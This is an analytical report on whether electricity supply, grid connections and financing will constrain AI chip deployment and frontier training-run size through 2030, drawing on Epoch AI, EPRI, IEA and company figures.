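Electricity is unlikely to stop a developer from training a model with 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, but it may limit how many chips the world can run at once. Companies have built record-size data centres faster than past trends suggested, partly by generating their own power. But the chips that factories could make by 2030 would need much more electricity than the International Energy Agency expects AI to use.

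### Power per chip

An H100's 700-watt rating covers only the chip. Its server also contains ordinary processors, fans and network equipment, so a standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. In a large cluster, each chip accounts for about 1,500 watts, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute, a US nonprofit.

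Nearly all of that power turns into heat. In a modern AI data centre, liquid coolant flows through metal plates in the servers and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors. Cooling and other building systems typically add 10–30% to the power the computing equipment uses.

Pilz and colleagues estimate a supercomputer's peak power with a simple formula:

**power = rated power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × building overhead**

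The factor of 2.03 covers the rest of the computing equipment. With 200,000 chips at 700 watts and a building overhead factor of 1.10, the formula gives 313 megawatts (MW) for xAI's Colossus, close to the 300 MW that EPRI lists.

Newer chips are rated for more power but do more work per watt. Nvidia's B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and does about 60% more arithmetic per watt than the H100, released two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year. Estimates of the long-run rate differ mainly because they cover different chips. Efficiency improved by 26% a year across 47 GPUs released between 2010 and 2023, and by 40% a year across nine of the most widely used AI chips since 2019, though with so few chips the estimate ranges from 30% to 60%. For whole supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found an improvement of 34% a year.

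The higher estimates fit the largest data centres best. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its electric power every ten months. Computing power has thus grown 3.3-fold a year and electric power 2.3-fold, which means computing power per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year.

Most future gains in energy efficiency will have to come from the chips themselves. Google's data centers already use only about 1.1 times as much power as the servers inside them, so better cooling could save at most 9%. Removing all the overhead inside the servers would halve power use at best. EPRI cites an estimate that the current type of processor could become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient. At 30% a year, even a 50-fold gain would take 15 years.

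### How much power one run may need

EPRI's white paper forecasts that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW). The calculation divides the growth in training compute by the two things that hold down power demand:

**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)**

If training compute grows fourfold each year, while chips become 1.4 times as efficient and training runs become 1.26 times as long, the power needed for a run grows 2.27-fold a year. The measured rate since 2018 is 2.2-fold a year.

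EPRI assumes that through 2030 compute keeps growing about 4.2-fold a year, efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year, and run length grows by only 10% to 20% a year. The lower efficiency figure is the average of the 26% and 40% estimates, and the higher one adds a doubling over five years from the switch to 8-bit numbers. EPRI drew values at random from these ranges and got a middle estimate of 2.6-fold growth in power each year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9.

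The fitted trend reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Five more years of growth would bring it to 4 GW at 2.2-fold a year, 9.5 GW at 2.6-fold or 16 GW at 2.9-fold.

The upper half of the range depends on the formula's doubtful assumption that developers will build larger clusters to keep compute on trend if training runs stop getting longer. EPRI acknowledges that they could instead accept slower growth in compute. Epoch AI also cautions that the forecast does not model in detail whether anyone can supply this much power.

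Training runs in 2026 appear to use slightly less power than forecast. EPRI estimates that a B200 draws close to 2,000 watts, including its share of other equipment, so the 100,000 Blackwell GPUs that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra would draw about 200 MW. The forecast implies roughly 260 to 400 MW by the middle of 2026. From 200 MW, power would have to grow 2.35-fold a year to reach 4 GW by the start of 2030, which is close to the historical rate. Reaching 16 GW by then would require 3.5-fold annual growth, which is implausible. The 400,000 GPUs that OpenAI plans to bring online would draw about 800 MW. A single run using all of them in mid-2027 would be close to the forecast's middle path.

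Pilz and colleagues reached a similar number by extending the trends in supercomputers, starting from Colossus in March 2025. If chip numbers and hardware costs keep growing at their past rates and power keeps doubling about every 13 months, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. The buildings would add about $90 billion.

They thought the chips and the money were attainable but doubted that a single site could get 9 GW of power, which is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and far more than any existing industrial site uses. They expected developers to spread training over several sites instead. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects the same, noting that the largest US power plant has a capacity of only about 7 GW.

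A run of 10²⁹ FLOP might draw much less than 9 GW. At 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, it would take about 8 million H100-equivalents running for six months. Chips now need roughly 900 watts per H100-equivalent, including all overheads. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, chips sold in 2029 will need about 330 watts, and the run would draw 2.6 GW. A three-month run would draw twice as much. If efficiency improves only 1.26-fold a year, the six-month run would draw 3.6 GW.

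### The largest data centres

The table shows some sites that have held the record for power, followed by sites that Epoch AI expects to set new records. The power figures cover computing equipment only, so each site's total demand is somewhat higher. The last column shows electrical power per unit of computing power.

| Date | Site | Power | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
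| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW | 80,000 | 2,960 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW | 200,000 | 1,390 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW | 300,000 | 1,330 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW | 690,000 | 1,320 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1.1 million | 860 |
| February 2027 (expected) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | – | – |
| January 2028 (expected) | Meta, Hyperion | 1,676 MW | 3.7 million | 450 |
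| March 2028 (expected) | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million | 1,130 |
| May 2028 (expected) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | – | – |

Colossus 2 is still the largest known site, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's latest estimate. SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

Electric power is a poor guide to how much computing a site can do. New Carlisle had nearly as much electric power in March 2026 as Colossus 2 had in June, but only about 60% of the computing capacity, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Colossus 2's Nvidia Blackwells. By 2028, Hyperion should do more than twice as much computing as New Carlisle with less electricity.

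Large sites have grown faster than the trends in the supercomputer study. Extending those trends gives 600 MW for the largest machine in June 2026, including cooling, and Colossus 2 exceeded that by more than half. But planned sites would raise the power record only 2.4-fold from June 2026 to May 2028, doubling it every 18 months instead of every ten. The largest site in mid-2028 would be only slightly ahead of the study's extrapolation of 2 GW. If the slower pace continued, the record would reach nearly 6 GW in June 2030.

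The slowdown may be less severe than it looks, because Epoch AI can list only the projects it knows about, and companies can turn empty land into a working data center in under two years. A company could start building in 2027 and still break a record in 2029. Even on current plans, Fairwater Wisconsin would have nearly enough power in 2028 for the six-month run of 10²⁹ FLOP described above, although its chips would be older and less efficient than those sold in 2029.

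### Electricity for all the world's AI chips

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is more cautious than the AI researchers. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. In November 2026 the agency projected about 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

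To compare this with the power of chips, the yearly totals have to become gigawatts. One gigawatt running all year supplies 8.76 TWh.

1. Data centres' use rises by 515 TWh from 2025 to 2030. Three quarters of that is 386 TWh, or an average of 44 GW.
2. AI's starting point has to come from the earlier projection. In it, AI data centres use about as much as all others by 2030, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*, or about 475 TWh. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* implies that they used a third of that in 2025, or about 160 TWh.
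3. Adding the two gives about 550 TWh for AI in 2030, an average of 62 GW.
4. Data centres do not run at full power all the time. If they average 70% of capacity, as EPRI assumes, AI would need just under 90 GW of capacity in 2030, about 63 GW more than in 2025.

That increase looks too small for the chips already on sale. If manufacturers sell 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and each draws about 900 watts, those chips will need 30 GW, nearly half the increase the IEA expects over five years.

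Other projections of AI's power capacity in 2030 are mostly higher. The last three rows use the previous section's chip production cases, assuming that efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year and that all chips sold by the end of 2029 are running in 2030. Chips sold before 2026 account for about 26 GW of each total.

| Basis of the projection | AI capacity worldwide in 2030 |
|---|---|
| IEA, November 2026, converted as above | 90 GW |
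| EPRI, with AI investment growing 5% a year | 60 GW |
| EPRI, with AI investment growing 40% a year | 100 GW |
| EPRI, from the trend in installed Nvidia chips | 120 GW |
| EPRI, from fast growth in chip production | 140 GW |
| Chip production, low case | 145 GW |
| Chip production, middle case | 210 GW |
| Chip production, high case | 290 GW |

In the low case, the computing power sold grows 1.4-fold a year and efficiency improves at the same rate, so each year's chips need the same 30 GW as those sold in 2026. Even if every chip sold before 2026 were scrapped, the rest would need about 120 GW.

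EPRI's projections probably start too low. They assume 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, but companies sold more computing power that year than in all previous years combined. Ostrovsky estimates AI's power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts and says that US AI data centres alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade. If the United States kept its 72% share of the world's AI computing power, that would imply about 140 GW worldwide.

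Data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, and the capital spending of five technology companies now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production. Even so, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps the agency's outlook for 2030 close to its 2025 version, because of bottlenecks in the supply of energy and technology.

AI will probably need more than 90 GW in 2030, because companies have already bought so many chips and are building the sites to hold them. Supplying the 210 GW of the middle case would be much harder. Limited power may keep chip sales below what the factories could make, since few companies will buy chips they cannot power.

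A shortage of that kind would limit the total number of chips in use more than the size of the largest training run. If AI's power capacity grew only as much as the IEA expects, the world could still run about 145 million H100-equivalents in 2030, assuming new chips need about 500 watts on average. A six-month training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need 8 million, less than 6% of the total.

### Grid connections and gas turbines

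A large data centre usually needs new equipment to connect it to the grid, and sometimes new transmission lines and power plants. Ostrovsky says these connections have been the bottleneck for AI companies. The IEA's November outlook also lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment as limits on growth, Asianet Newsable reports. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the IEA does not expect companies to build all of them. In the UK, the 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand.

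Such totals probably overstate eventual demand, since a company can apply for power in several places and build in only one. But a speculative application can still lengthen the wait for everyone behind it.

Many companies avoid the wait by burning natural gas on site. Gas turbines helped xAI quickly open the first phase of Colossus, with about 140 MW, in 2024. When xAI doubled the number of chips, it used gas generators while waiting for the local grid to supply 300 MW. Meta's Hyperion will rely on three new gas plants. Ostrovsky reports that the nonrenewable share of data centres' electricity rose from about 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, mostly because of such plants, and may fall as more sites connect to the grid.

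Companies that generate their own power from gas on site can avoid the wait for a grid connection, but not the equipment shortage. They need turbines and, like companies that use the grid, they usually need transformers. If turbine makers can't keep up with demand, the companies with the most money will probably get turbines before smaller ones do.

Getting electricity in time is a much bigger problem than paying for it. Solar panels are another option, but they need batteries to run a data centre overnight, and current battery systems run out after a few hours.

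Data centres could also get connected sooner by agreeing to use less power when demand on the grid is highest. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25% at those times, equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. Owners should find this attractive, because they would lose far more computing by waiting an extra month for a connection. But the technical problems are significant, and companies have done little of this so far. Inference is easier to adjust than training, because an operator can send users' requests to a data centre in another region.

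### Local opposition

Gas turbines have made some data centres unpopular with their neighbours. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in parts of Memphis near Colossus after xAI installed its turbines.

The effect on electricity bills is less clear. A 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found that US states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have lower average prices, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame the regional grid operator's forecasts instead. In Texas, where prices depend less on forecasts, the increase was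 close to the national average.

Whatever the cause, higher bills give local politicians a reason to refuse permits or temporarily ban new data centres. A ban in one county would do little to slow AI, because companies can train models almost anywhere that has power and fibre-optic cable. Bans across several states would be more serious, especially where companies have already secured grid connections.

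### Delays to projects in 2026

The largest projects have mostly kept to their schedules. EPRI listed the main plans as of August 2025, and Epoch AI later recorded their progress. OpenAI's site in Abilene was due to have 200 MW in 2025, and its computing equipment reached 211 MW that December. Amazon planned 450 MW at New Carlisle for 2025 and had 626 MW by the end of the year. Meta's plan for 1.5 GW at Hyperion by the end of 2027 is still roughly on schedule.

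The next stage at New Carlisle has probably been delayed by about four months. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to reach 820,000 H100-equivalents that month. In September, it expected the next increase in power, to 1,037 MW, in October. Judging by the site's usual power per chip, both forecasts seem to refer to the same stage. Epoch AI does not give a reason for the change, which may be a correction to its estimate rather than a delay.

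Fairwater Wisconsin may be late too. An industry analyst expected the site to reach 1.5 GW by 2027, but Microsoft paused work on the later phases in January 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the site to have about 890,000 H100-equivalents in February 2027, which would need roughly half of the 1.5 GW. The site is now due to reach 2.3 GW in 2028, so Microsoft has enlarged the project since the pause.

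Difficulty getting grid connections has changed what companies build more clearly than any other obstacle, but it has not visibly delayed the record-size sites in 2026. Smaller projects may have fared worse. A list of the largest construction sites also leaves out any data centre that was never started because its owner couldn't get a connection.

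## Whether the money will last

The largest technology companies can probably pay for the chips that factories will make in 2027, although they now have to raise part of the money from investors. To keep the world's chip stock doubling every year, buyers would have to spend about $3.7 trillion in 2030, or 2.7% of world output. Investors are unlikely to provide that much unless AI revenue keeps growing by about 75% a year.

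### Capital spending and company forecasts

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the hyperscalers' yearly capital spending. The 2026 figure is partly a forecast, and the later figures are analysts' consensus forecasts.

| Year | Capital spending | Growth from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | – |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 1.6× |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.7× |
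| 2026 | $777 billion | 1.9× |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 1.4× |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1× |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 0.9× |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1× |

From 2023 to 2026, spending grew 72% a year. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds almost the same rate but puts the 2025 total at nearly $500 billion. This is probably because it counts new finance leases, long leases that work much like purchases. Companies differ on whether to include these leases, so totals from different sources rarely match.

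The four largest spenders raised their forecasts for 2026 during the year. The figures below are from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and, for Microsoft's third quarter, from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Spent in third quarter of 2026 | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
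| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The four companies together spent $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They haven't yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them.

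The analysts' forecast of almost no growth after 2027 deserves some scepticism. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Forecasts for 2029 could easily be further off, in either direction.

### What further growth would cost

Spending 70% more buys two to three times as much new computing power because each dollar buys more every year. Epoch AI uses a long-run improvement of about 30% a year, which gives 2.2-fold growth (1.7 × 1.3). The improvement in recent years has been faster, about 1.5-fold a year, which gives 2.5-fold growth and matches the recent growth in chip sales. Newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025, when hyperscalers were probably also devoting more of their budgets to AI.

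To work out what growth to 2030 would cost, we need world spending on AI. This differs from the hyperscalers' total because they also spend on other things and other companies also buy AI chips. The research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of hyperscalers' 2026 spending would go to AI, Silicon Canals reports. The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying the hyperscalers' $777 billion by 0.75 and dividing by 0.71 gives about $820 billion for the world in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of nearly $1 trillion is an annual rate, and spending rose during the year.

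The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Manufacturers sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million. At $820 billion, each costs about $25,000, including its share of buildings and power supply.
2. To double the stock in 2027, manufacturers must sell another 53 million.
3. If computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold, each H100-equivalent costs about $19,000 in 2027, for a total of $1.0 trillion.

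The table below repeats this calculation of worldwide AI spending for each year and for faster growth. The last column assumes that world output grows 3% a year, to about $135 trillion in 2030.

| Yearly growth of the stock | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Share of world output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $1.0 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $3.7 trillion | 2.7% |
| 2.5× | $1.5 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $5.6 trillion | $11 trillion | 8% |
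| 4× | $3.0 trillion | $9.4 trillion | $29 trillion | $88 trillion | 65% |

If computing power per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year instead, the totals for 2030 fall to $2.1 trillion, $6.1 trillion and $50 trillion. Fourfold growth is unaffordable either way, because spending would have to roughly triple every year, compared with doubling in the earlier $8 trillion example.

Doubling every year is close to the middle case for chip production, in which manufacturers will have sold 750 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. If world AI spending instead follows the analysts' consensus, converted in the same way, the total would reach only about 450 million, or 650 million with the faster improvement in price-performance.

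### Cash flow, shares and bonds

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for nearly everything from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew about 23% a year and cash capital spending about 70%. If these trends continue, spending overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though other reasonable starting dates or seasonal adjustments shift the crossing by about a quarter.

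Some companies reached that point sooner than their trends implied. Epoch AI's trend lines crossed in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta, but Fitzgerald reports that both companies, along with Amazon, already spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. A European fine and a build-up of TPU stock for sale contributed to Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall. The four largest companies still had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

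A company in this position can spend its savings, sell shares or borrow. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026), Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares in June, one of the largest share sales ever, and Meta was reportedly considering a sale of its own. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount and around 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings.

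Much of what the companies have committed to spend appears in neither their capital spending nor their debt. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion, mostly for leases that have not begun. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion when such commitments and guarantees are included, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). These contracts make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely but would make a later slump more painful, because the companies would owe the money even if they could not use the capacity.

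### How suppliers help their customers borrow

AI developers have much shorter financial records than the hyperscalers, so their suppliers sometimes guarantee their payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is getting more than 1 GW of Google TPUs this way.

A company set up for the deal borrows $34.5 billion, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the loans. Broadcom, which sells the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, and its maximum loss is reportedly $29 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, then cover any remaining shortfall. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last.

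Developers finance the buildings with separate loans. At five sites, they have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity for Fluidstack, which will rent the sites and supply them to Anthropic. Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Anthropic announced its building programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and lenders provided nearly $50 billion, much of it before its revenue rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. At the price of the first deal, the equipment alone would cost roughly $700 billion, more than twice the hyperscalers' bond issuance for 2026. One successful deal is therefore little evidence that lenders will fund the whole plan.

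The guarantees also concentrate risk. If demand for AI fell and Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would lose sales and owe money to lenders at the same time.

Smaller cloud companies seem to find money harder to get, since a company with Google or Broadcom behind it can borrow on terms that a start-up cannot. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck, ahead of computing power, when it introduced a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs up to $50 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the figure at $38 billion.

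### The autumn fall in share prices

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, their worst day ever, and Amazon's dropped about 7% that evening. Both companies had missed analysts' expectations for revenue and earnings. Investors disliked the spending, but Chittum reports that they also worried about Google's search business, which grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its results. Chip stocks fell further, and the PHLX index that tracks them lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December.

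The Bank of England warned on 26 November that, even after the falls, share prices were too high on some measures and depended heavily on AI delivering the profits that investors expect, according to Now Finance's *Bank of England: AI borrowing surge adds to financial risks* (2026). It also said that AI financing had become so complex, circular and opaque that trouble in one part was increasingly likely to spread to others. The Broadcom guarantee is a good example, because Broadcom sells the chips and also guarantees the loan that pays for them.

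The largest buyers' October results contain no sign that they had cut orders. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Samsung's memory for 2027 is sold out, which also suggests strong demand. But these statements came before the November falls, so they don't show how buyers will respond to them. Nvidia reported on 17 November that its quarterly revenue had doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua, but most of that revenue reflects orders placed months before.

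Lower share prices matter most to companies that still need to raise money. Alphabet would now have to sell a larger stake in itself to raise as much as it did in June.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Their revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated relative to OpenAI's because Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy its models through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

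Revenue growth has slowed since the spring. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, to $17 billion (Nolan, 2026). Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year. But third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, barely above the $65 billion annual rate that Anthropic had reportedly reached by the end of July, so growth may have slowed further during the quarter. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

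OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about as fast as their revenue has. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and is now spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025 and about the same as its current annualised revenue.

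Computing and infrastructure took up 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic's third-quarter computing and infrastructure spending reached $9.9 billion* (2026). About half of that spending went on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, though Nolan notes that it would have made a profit without share-based pay and $2 billion of charges for a donation scheme.

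Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualised revenue, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit would pay for more than three years of computing at the current rate, but less than one year at four times that rate.

OpenAI's own plans imply a marked slowdown. In April it projected $121 billion of computing spending for 2028, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Reaching that from $50 billion in 2026 would take growth of about 1.6-fold a year, whereas spending has recently been tripling each year. OpenAI may have raised its plans since then, but it could hardly keep tripling its spending for long, because that would bring it to $4 trillion in 2030.

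### Whether revenue justifies the spending

A company pays for a data centre up front but deducts the cost from its profits over several years, which is called depreciation. Hyperscalers can therefore report rising profits while running out of cash. Alphabet depreciates servers over about six years and data centres over seven to 40 years. Servers and networking make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure.

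The table applies that 65% to the $820 billion invested in AI in 2026. It assumes that buildings last 20 years and investors want a 6% return, and uses Epoch AI's estimate that a gigawatt costs $0.9 billion a year to operate.

| Yearly cost of AI investments made in 2026 | Servers last six years | Four years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $89 billion | $133 billion | $178 billion |
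| Buildings | $14 billion | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| Return to investors | $49 billion | $49 billion | $49 billion |
| Electricity and other operating costs | $19 billion | $19 billion | $19 billion |
| Total | $171 billion | $215 billion | $260 billion |

You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. That would roughly cover the 2026 investments if the servers last six years, but it would leave almost nothing for the data centres that companies built earlier or for AI developers' staff. However, Google and Meta use some of the chips to select advertisements and posts, and the money this earns does not count as generative AI revenue.

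So companies are building for revenue they do not yet have. By the same method, a chip stock that doubles every year would cost about $1.9 trillion a year to own and run by 2030, and revenue would have to grow about 1.75-fold a year to cover that. On the analysts' flatter path, the cost would be about $1.1 trillion a year, and revenue would have to grow just over 1.5-fold a year.

Supporters of the spending can point out that both rates are well below what OpenAI and Anthropic have achieved. You and Bye argue that if the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving then, because customers take years to adopt existing technology. Cloud companies also report strong demand, with Microsoft's cloud revenue growing 48% and Google's more than doubling in the third quarter. Alphabet's chief executive,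 Sundar Pichai, has argued that spending too little is far riskier than spending too much.

That reasoning makes sense for Alphabet, but it is weak evidence that the industry's total spending is sound, since every competitor can reason the same way. Cloud growth is also only partly independent evidence, because some of the demand is funded by investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies rent most of their computing from the hyperscalers and together spend over $30 billion a year more than they earn, according to The Decoder.

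Sceptics also argue that revenue from new products usually surges and then grows more slowly. ChatGPT raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, and growth then fell to threefold. Coding agents may have produced a similar surge in 2026. Competition is also pushing prices down, and lower prices and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. S&P Global (2026) expects the investment cycle to turn when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Analysts forecast that five companies will account for 52% of all capital spending by the S&P 500 in 2028, up from 13% in 2020, so investment would stop growing if just two or three of them changed their plans.

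The hyperscalers have largely committed to another increase in spending in 2027, which looks reasonable given their current revenue. But that revenue does not justify growth of 70% a year after 2027. Spending will probably grow much more slowly from 2028, unless AI takes over a much larger part of paid work by then.

### How long the chips stay useful

The right depreciation period depends on how quickly better chips arrive. If computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, matching the performance of a three-year-old chip costs 46% of that chip's original price. Alphabet, which depreciates its chips over six years, would value it at 50%, so six years looks about right. If computing power per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, matching the chip costs only 30% of its original price, and a six-year period overstates its value.

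A chip's earnings also depend on how scarce chips are. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1, which xAI began operating in 2024, and part of Colossus 2. The hardware in Colossus 1 cost an estimated $7 billion. Renters would not pay this much if new chips were easy to get. When the shortage ends, rents for old chips will probably fall quickly, and the chips may stop being profitable sooner than their owners assumed, just as the owners' revenue weakens.

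A chip that no longer earns back its purchase price can still be worth running. Its owner has already paid for it, so the rental income only has to cover electricity and upkeep. A financial slump would therefore hurt the companies that own the chips more than it would reduce the amount of computing available.

### If spending stops growing

If AI spending stayed at $820 billion a year and computing power per dollar kept improving 1.3-fold a year, the stock would grow from 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 96 million a year later and about 320 million by the end of 2030. Annual growth would slow from 1.8-fold in 2027 to 1.4-fold in 2030, then gradually approach 1.3-fold. If chips lasted only five years, owners would have scrapped everything sold before 2026 by the end of 2030, leaving about 300 million.

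Even a crash in spending would not shrink the stock of AI chips at first. If spending halved in 2027 and stayed at that level, the world would still have about 185 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, before subtracting scrapped chips. The stock would stop growing only if chips also stopped getting cheaper. If sales stayed at 33 million H100-equivalents a year and chips lasted five years, the stock would level off at 165 million around the end of 2030, three times its present size.

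A developer short of money could quickly stem its losses by moving chips from research to serving paying customers, but its training runs would then stop growing long before the world's chip stock did.

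## How much compute one training run could use in 2030

If the world has about 400 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, the largest training run could reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by using 2.5% of them. The largest runs in 2025 used roughly the same share. A much larger run would probably require a developer to use a third or more of its chips to train one model. Most developers have used a much smaller fraction, because they also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

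### How single runs outgrew the chip stock

Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 4.8-fold a year, while the computing power of the world's Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold. Training compute has therefore grown about 2.1-fold a year relative to the chips' total computing power, because runs have lasted longer and used a larger share of the chips.

Epoch AI's comparison of actual training runs with hypothetical one-year runs on the same hardware allows a rough breakdown of the growth in training compute. The computing power used for the runs grew 3.2-fold a year, and longer runs account for the remaining factor of 1.5. Because the total stock of computing power grew 2.3-fold a year, the share used by a single run grew by a factor of about 1.4. But if the runs' computing power grew only 2.4-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's lower estimate, that share hardly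 rose.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one training run could use about 2.5% of installed AI chip capacity while in progress. That equals 100,000 of the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia's customers had installed at the end of 2024, or as many chips as xAI's Colossus had when it opened. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B earlier in 2024 on 16,000 H100s, about 0.4% of that stock.

The share seems to have stopped rising since then. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra on about 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, when at least 16 million were running, so the run used at most 1.6% of them. That total includes every designer's chips, and counting the same way for 2025 would lower that year's share to about 2%.

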